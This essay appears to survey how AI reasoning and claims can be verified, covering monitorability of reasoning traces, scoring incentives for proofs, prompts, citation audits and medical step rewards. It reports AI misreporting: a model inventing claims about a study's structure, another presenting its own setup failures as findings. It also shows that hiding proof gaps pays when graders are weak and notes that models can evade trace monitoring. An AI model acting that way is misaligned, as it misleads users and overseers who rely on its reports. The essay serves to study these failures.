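Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the value of traces for monitoring could be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Leaving traces unpenalised won't necessarily preserve that value. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what they write in their traces, and that other changes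 make them better at reasoning without a trace. The researchers call these abilities imperfect measures, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces.

### When it pays to submit a proof

A model loses nothing by guessing if its outcome reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If wrong answers get a negative score, guessing can lower its total. The third batch of First Proof scored wrong answers this way, and Anthropic's Siege submitted proofs for only five of the ten problems.

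Suppose that a solution scores +1 if it passes, −1 if it fails and 0 if it is blank or openly partial, and let p be the probability that a submitted proof passes. The expected score is

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1,$$

so submitting pays only if p is greater than 50%. A proof with a 30% chance would lose 0.4 points on average. If Siege's chances had been that low on each of the five problems it declined, submitting all five would have cost it two points. More generally, if a failed proof costs b points, the break-even probability is b/(1 + b), which is 75% for b = 3 and 90% for b = 9. (The real scores in First Proof could also fall between −1 and 1, which moves the threshold somewhat.)

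Here p is the probability that the proof is correct, not that the theorem is true. A system may assign a lemma a 95% probability of being true and still be able to identify that it has no proof of it. A solution that asserts the lemma without proof will probably fail if careful referees read it. The system does better to prove what it can and state the gap, which at least scores 0.

This incentive depends on referees who find gaps. Suppose that a proof contains a serious gap and the grader notices it with probability d. Submitting the proof as if it were complete then has an expected score of

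$$(1-d) - d = 1 - 2d,$$

so hiding the gap pays whenever the grader would miss it more than half the time. Llama 4 Maverick passed at least about 70% of the bad proofs in the test by Gonzalez and colleagues. With such a grader, a proof with a hidden gap would gain 0.4 points or more on average, and the penalty would have to exceed 2.3 points before honesty paid better. A higher penalty can thus make up for a weak grader, but it also discourages a model from submitting sound proofs about which it is unsure.

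Developers can also train models to abstain when uncertain. Nie and colleagues mention an earlier method, TruthRL, that encourages this with a three-valued reward in GRPO. If the reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, and a group of n responses contains c right answers and w wrong ones, the mean reward is (c − w)/n. An abstention then has a positive advantage exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones. This discourages bad guesses, but a model that guesses right more often than not will still get a higher average reward by guessing than by abstaining, whether or not it justifies its answer.

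### Prompts that demand a proof

A prompt can rule out particular evasions, though it can't change what training has rewarded. The prompt that OpenAI published for its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture tells a model to reject claims that an unproved statement is "routine". That line was widely discussed in July 2026.

The line is about one kind of gap, an unproved "global compatibility statement". In this problem, a model might choose suitable cycles in each part of a graph and then write, without proof, that they fit together so that every edge lies in exactly two cycles. Making them fit can be the whole difficulty.

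The prompt also tells the model to use up to 64 agents and have some of them attack every candidate proof. It lists what they should look for:

- edges that the cycles don't cover exactly twice;
- closed routes that repeat an edge and so aren't cycles;
- bridges that appear when the proof reduces the graph to a simpler one;
- circular use of a statement equivalent to the conjecture.

These instructions are much more specific than a request for rigour. General requests had little effect in the tests by Guo and colleagues, and they didn't prevent ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's faulty citations in First Proof's June round. OpenAI's list gives the checking agents particular properties to test, and an agent that didn't write the proof may be less likely to approve it.

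Other parts of the prompt could encourage unjustified steps. The model is told to assume that a complete proof exists and to keep going when its approaches fail. One passage tells it to report the "exact remaining gap" if no proof survives the checks, but a later one forbids it to return a partial result. A model that followed the later passage and found no proof would have no honest way to stop. The main protection against a false claim of proof is the requirement that every proof withstand attempts to find flaws in it.

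Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American (*ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*) that most of the prompt is there to make the model put in the necessary effort. The model took just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, although the prompt had told it to spend at least eight hours. It evidently didn't follow every instruction, and we can't tell from a single success which ones made a difference. Thomas Bloom praised the proof but criticised its lack of citations, which the prompt had never asked for.

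## Unverified assertions outside mathematics

A claim about a contract, a patient or a piece of software can't be proved like a theorem. It needs another kind of evidence, and each kind can leave its own gap:

| Claim | Evidence that would justify it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "The lease requires 60 days' notice." | A cited passage | A later amendment changed the period |
| "The drug lowers blood pressure." | A measurement | The patients also changed their diet |
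| "The invoices add up to $41,300." | A tool's output | The model left out an invoice |
| "I ran the tests and they passed." | A record of the action | The tests don't cover the new code |

Such evidence makes a claim likely without guaranteeing it.

### Auditing claims against cited passages

A model can misstate a fact even when the right passage is in its prompt. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small models prompts that assigned a word to each of two keys, with filler text after each assignment, and then asked for the first key's word. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B got none of 400 prompts right. When the researchers restated the assignment every 128 tokens, it got 399 right.

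They also describe a way to audit a trace. The model writes its reasoning as a list of short claims, each with the passages it relies on and, optionally, a confidence level. A separate verifier model labels each claim as entailed by the context, contradicted by it, absent from it, or unverifiable. The system then derives the answer using only the verified claims, much as premise tracking does in proofs.

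A further test checks whether the cited passage makes any difference. The system replaces the passage with a placeholder and asks the verifier again. Let o be the model's stated confidence, p₁ the verifier's probability that the claim is entailed when it sees the passage, and p₀ its probability when it doesn't. The distance between two probabilities a and b, in bits, is

$$D(a \,\|\, b) = a\log_2\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

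The stated confidence requires $D(o \,\|\, p_0)$ bits of evidence, and the passage supplies $D(p_1 \,\|\, p_0)$ bits. If it supplies less than the claim requires, the system flags the claim. Suppose that a model states three claims about a lease, each with 90% confidence:

| Claim and cited clause | p₀ | p₁ | Bits required | Bits supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Notice is 60 days", citing a clause that says so | 0.05 | 0.97 | 3.43 | 4.00 | Passes |
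| "Leaving early is free", citing a clause that doesn't mention fees | 0.05 | 0.60 | 3.43 | 1.65 | Flagged |
| "A lease is a contract", citing a clause about parking | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0 | Flagged |

(Karim and colleagues give 3.2 bits for raising a probability from 0.05 to 0.9, but their formula gives 3.43.)

The first two results don't depend on the redaction. When o and p₁ are both greater than p₀, the claim passes exactly when p₁ is at least o. Redaction matters in the third case, where the verifier would have accepted the claim without the cited passage. Redaction can also flag a good citation if another passage states the same fact, because hiding one copy changes little.

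The formula also doesn't distinguish evidence for a claim from evidence against it. A passage that lowers a claim's probability from 0.5 to 0.01 supplies 0.92 bits, more than the 0.53 bits required for 90% confidence, so the verifier has to catch such a claim with its "contradicted" label.

In their experiments, Karim and colleagues used a fixed target of 75% in place of the stated confidence:

| Task and model | Traces that passed | Right answers among passed traces | Right answers among flagged traces |
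|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at a distance of 1,024 tokens, Mistral-7B | 54.8% | 100% | 97.0% |
| Recall at a distance of 2,048 tokens, Mistral-7B | 68.6% | 99.5% | 63.7% |
| Reading comprehension, Llama-3.1-8B | 21.1% | 83.3% | 61.5% |

On the recall tasks, passing the audit was strong evidence of a right answer, but a flag was often a false alarm, as with the Nemotron panel. On reading comprehension, which is closer to ordinary use, the audit flagged almost four fifths of the traces, and one in six of those that passed still had a wrong answer. Both models are small and old. The audit also doesn't show how a model reached its answer, because the model could find supporting passages afterwards.

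### Medical reasoning

Developers can also reward the use of evidence during training. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer medical questions by searching a library of articles, textbooks and guidelines and citing what they found. The training criteria follow the five stages of evidence-based medicine. Clinicians helped design the first version, and an automatic procedure cut 26 criteria to 15 by merging overlapping ones and dropping those that nearly all traces met or nearly all failed. A medical expert made the final edits.

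Each stage has three yes-or-no criteria. The table shows one criterion per stage, with a four-billion-parameter model's scores for the whole stage before and after training.

| Stage | Steps judged | Example of a criterion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | The first step | The model narrows the problem to a specific question | 87.0% | 90.4% |
| Acquire | Each search | The query keeps details that could change the answer, such as the patient's age | 30.2% | 53.9% |
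| Appraise | Steps that follow a search | Cited passages support the claims without any unstated inference | 26.1% | 48.5% |
| Apply | Steps that follow a search | The model rules out alternatives by citing evidence | 23.3% | 41.4% |
| Assess | The final answer | The model admits when the evidence is weak | 9.0% | 19.1% |

One question asks which metal has accumulated in a patient with psychiatric symptoms, movement problems and rings around the corneas. An untrained model cited a real passage that lists other possible diagnoses and concluded that the metal was "probably lead", which the passage did not support. The trained model cited a passage that attributes such rings to copper deposits.

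During training, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored each step against the criteria for its stage. The algorithm compared the step's score with the scores of other steps that answered the same question and followed similar search results. It added this comparison, weighted by 0.05, to the ordinary advantage for a correct final answer.

Average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks was 52.5% with search alone, 56.5% after training with an outcome reward, and 61.2% when training also used the step scores. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the figures were 38.6%, 41.0% and 47.8%. Adding one process score for the whole response, instead of one for each step, raised accuracy by at most half a point over the outcome reward alone.

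More than half of the larger model's improvement over the outcome reward came from one benchmark of medical calculations, where accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on another benchmark.

The higher stage scores are weaker evidence of better reasoning, because training rewarded the same criteria. One criterion gives credit only if the model names a tempting answer, finds the evidence against it and drops it. A model could learn to write "I initially thought" about a guess it never made. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models may satisfy the criteria without eliminating unsupported claims. Even after training, the larger model scored below 50% on three of the five stages, and just under 20% on one of those.

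### Accurate figures with invented explanations

Frontier models also mix supported and unsupported claims. Luis Sánchez of the company Toryx documents a case from 3 September 2026 in a study of how models answer questions about financial documents (Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*). He was preparing the paper with the help of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The model gave him accurate tables from his result files, along with three invented claims about the study's structure:

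- it misdescribed what one of his scripts does;
- it stated that the study had no way of testing questions that need many linked look-ups;
- it predicted how hostile reviewers would attack the paper, based on a set of tested models that it had not verified.

The tone was the same throughout. After Sánchez noticed inconsistencies and checked the files, the model wrote that "the tables were real; the fabrications were mine." It also wrote that it had invented the claims to sound complete, but that explanation is also unverified.

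The user involved reported this single session, and the transcript isn't public. It shows that such a mixture can occur, but not how often. Checking a few figures isn't enough, because every figure in the tables could be right while the explanation beside them was false.

Sánchez proposes that each claim should come with a receipt, a pointer that another person can check against a preserved file. A receipt would have worked well for the claim about the script, because anyone could open the script. The claim that the study lacked a certain test is harder to support this way, because no single passage shows that something is absent, so its receipt would have to record where the model had looked.

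In the study, six frontier models answered 41 questions and stated their confidence in each answer. When the relevant documents were mixed with irrelevant ones, the models stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for 72% of their wrong answers. The exact figure is uncertain, because a provisional regrading that accepts more answers as correct lowers it to about half.

### Claims to have run a check

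The claim "I ran the tests and they passed" describes an event, so a reader can check it against a log. The log may show that the tests passed, that they failed, that the model ran different tests, or that it ran none. To measure how often models make false claims of this kind, researchers would need a complete log that the model can't edit and a count of all the model's claims to have checked something.

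The comparison is less conclusive for checks that don't use a tool. In Dai and Fan's counting experiment, a model reported "multiple checks" although its trace contained no count. The report is unsupported, but a model can do some work without writing it down, whereas a command that is missing from a complete log never ran. Neither Dai and Fan's example nor Sánchez's session shows how often models make false claims about checking.

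A model can also run a real test and misread it. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

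Suppose a tested model would answer 90% of the questions correctly with enough tokens. If the lost runs were typical and counted as wrong, its measured score would be 0.78 × 90%, or about 70%. A reader could confirm from a log that every run took place and that the score was 70%. The assertion that the score reflects the model's ability would still be unverified, and testing it would require repeating the lost runs with a higher token limit.

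Epoch AI later tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its work tasks, and none met the standard it expects of its employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. That result alone doesn't show how often a model misread its own experiments.

### Which findings from mathematics carry over

The best-supported finding outside mathematics is the advantage of judging steps separately. *FaithMed* reports it, as do Nie and colleagues for questions about a given text and Xie and colleagues for mathematics. All three studies used fairly small models and relied on other models to judge the steps.

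Models seem to invent citations less often than they used to. In a 2023 test, 55% of ChatGPT's citations in short literature reviews were fake. Queen and Zou repeated the test in *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026) and found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations, though some other models still did. The test only checks whether a source exists, so it doesn't detect real sources that fail to support the claim. Some of the faulty citations in research-level proofs were to real sources that didn't contain the result, and the medical example has the same fault.

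Grader models probably transfer less well, because many questions outside mathematics have no agreed solution to compare an answer with. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports on 6,749 scientists who rated AI-generated research ideas based on their own papers. Automated evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings. A small model trained on those ratings did up to 27% better than leading models and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. But the scientists rated qualities such as novelty and how likely an idea was to be true, so the result is only weak evidence of how well a grader would spot a missing citation.

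A grader can also fail because of its answer key. In Sánchez's study, the key for one question required a detail that the question hadn't asked for. Only 12 of 36 answers passed, all from the three models that included it. A model used as a grader may also favor its own output, and Queen and Zou found that this bias has become stronger in newer models.

Referees found that models tend to gloss over the hardest step of a proof. The studies of medicine, documents and research tasks didn't record how hard the unsupported steps were, so they can't show whether models do the same outside mathematics. To test this, experts would need to mark the difficult steps in advance, so that researchers could compare how often models support those steps with how often they support routine ones.
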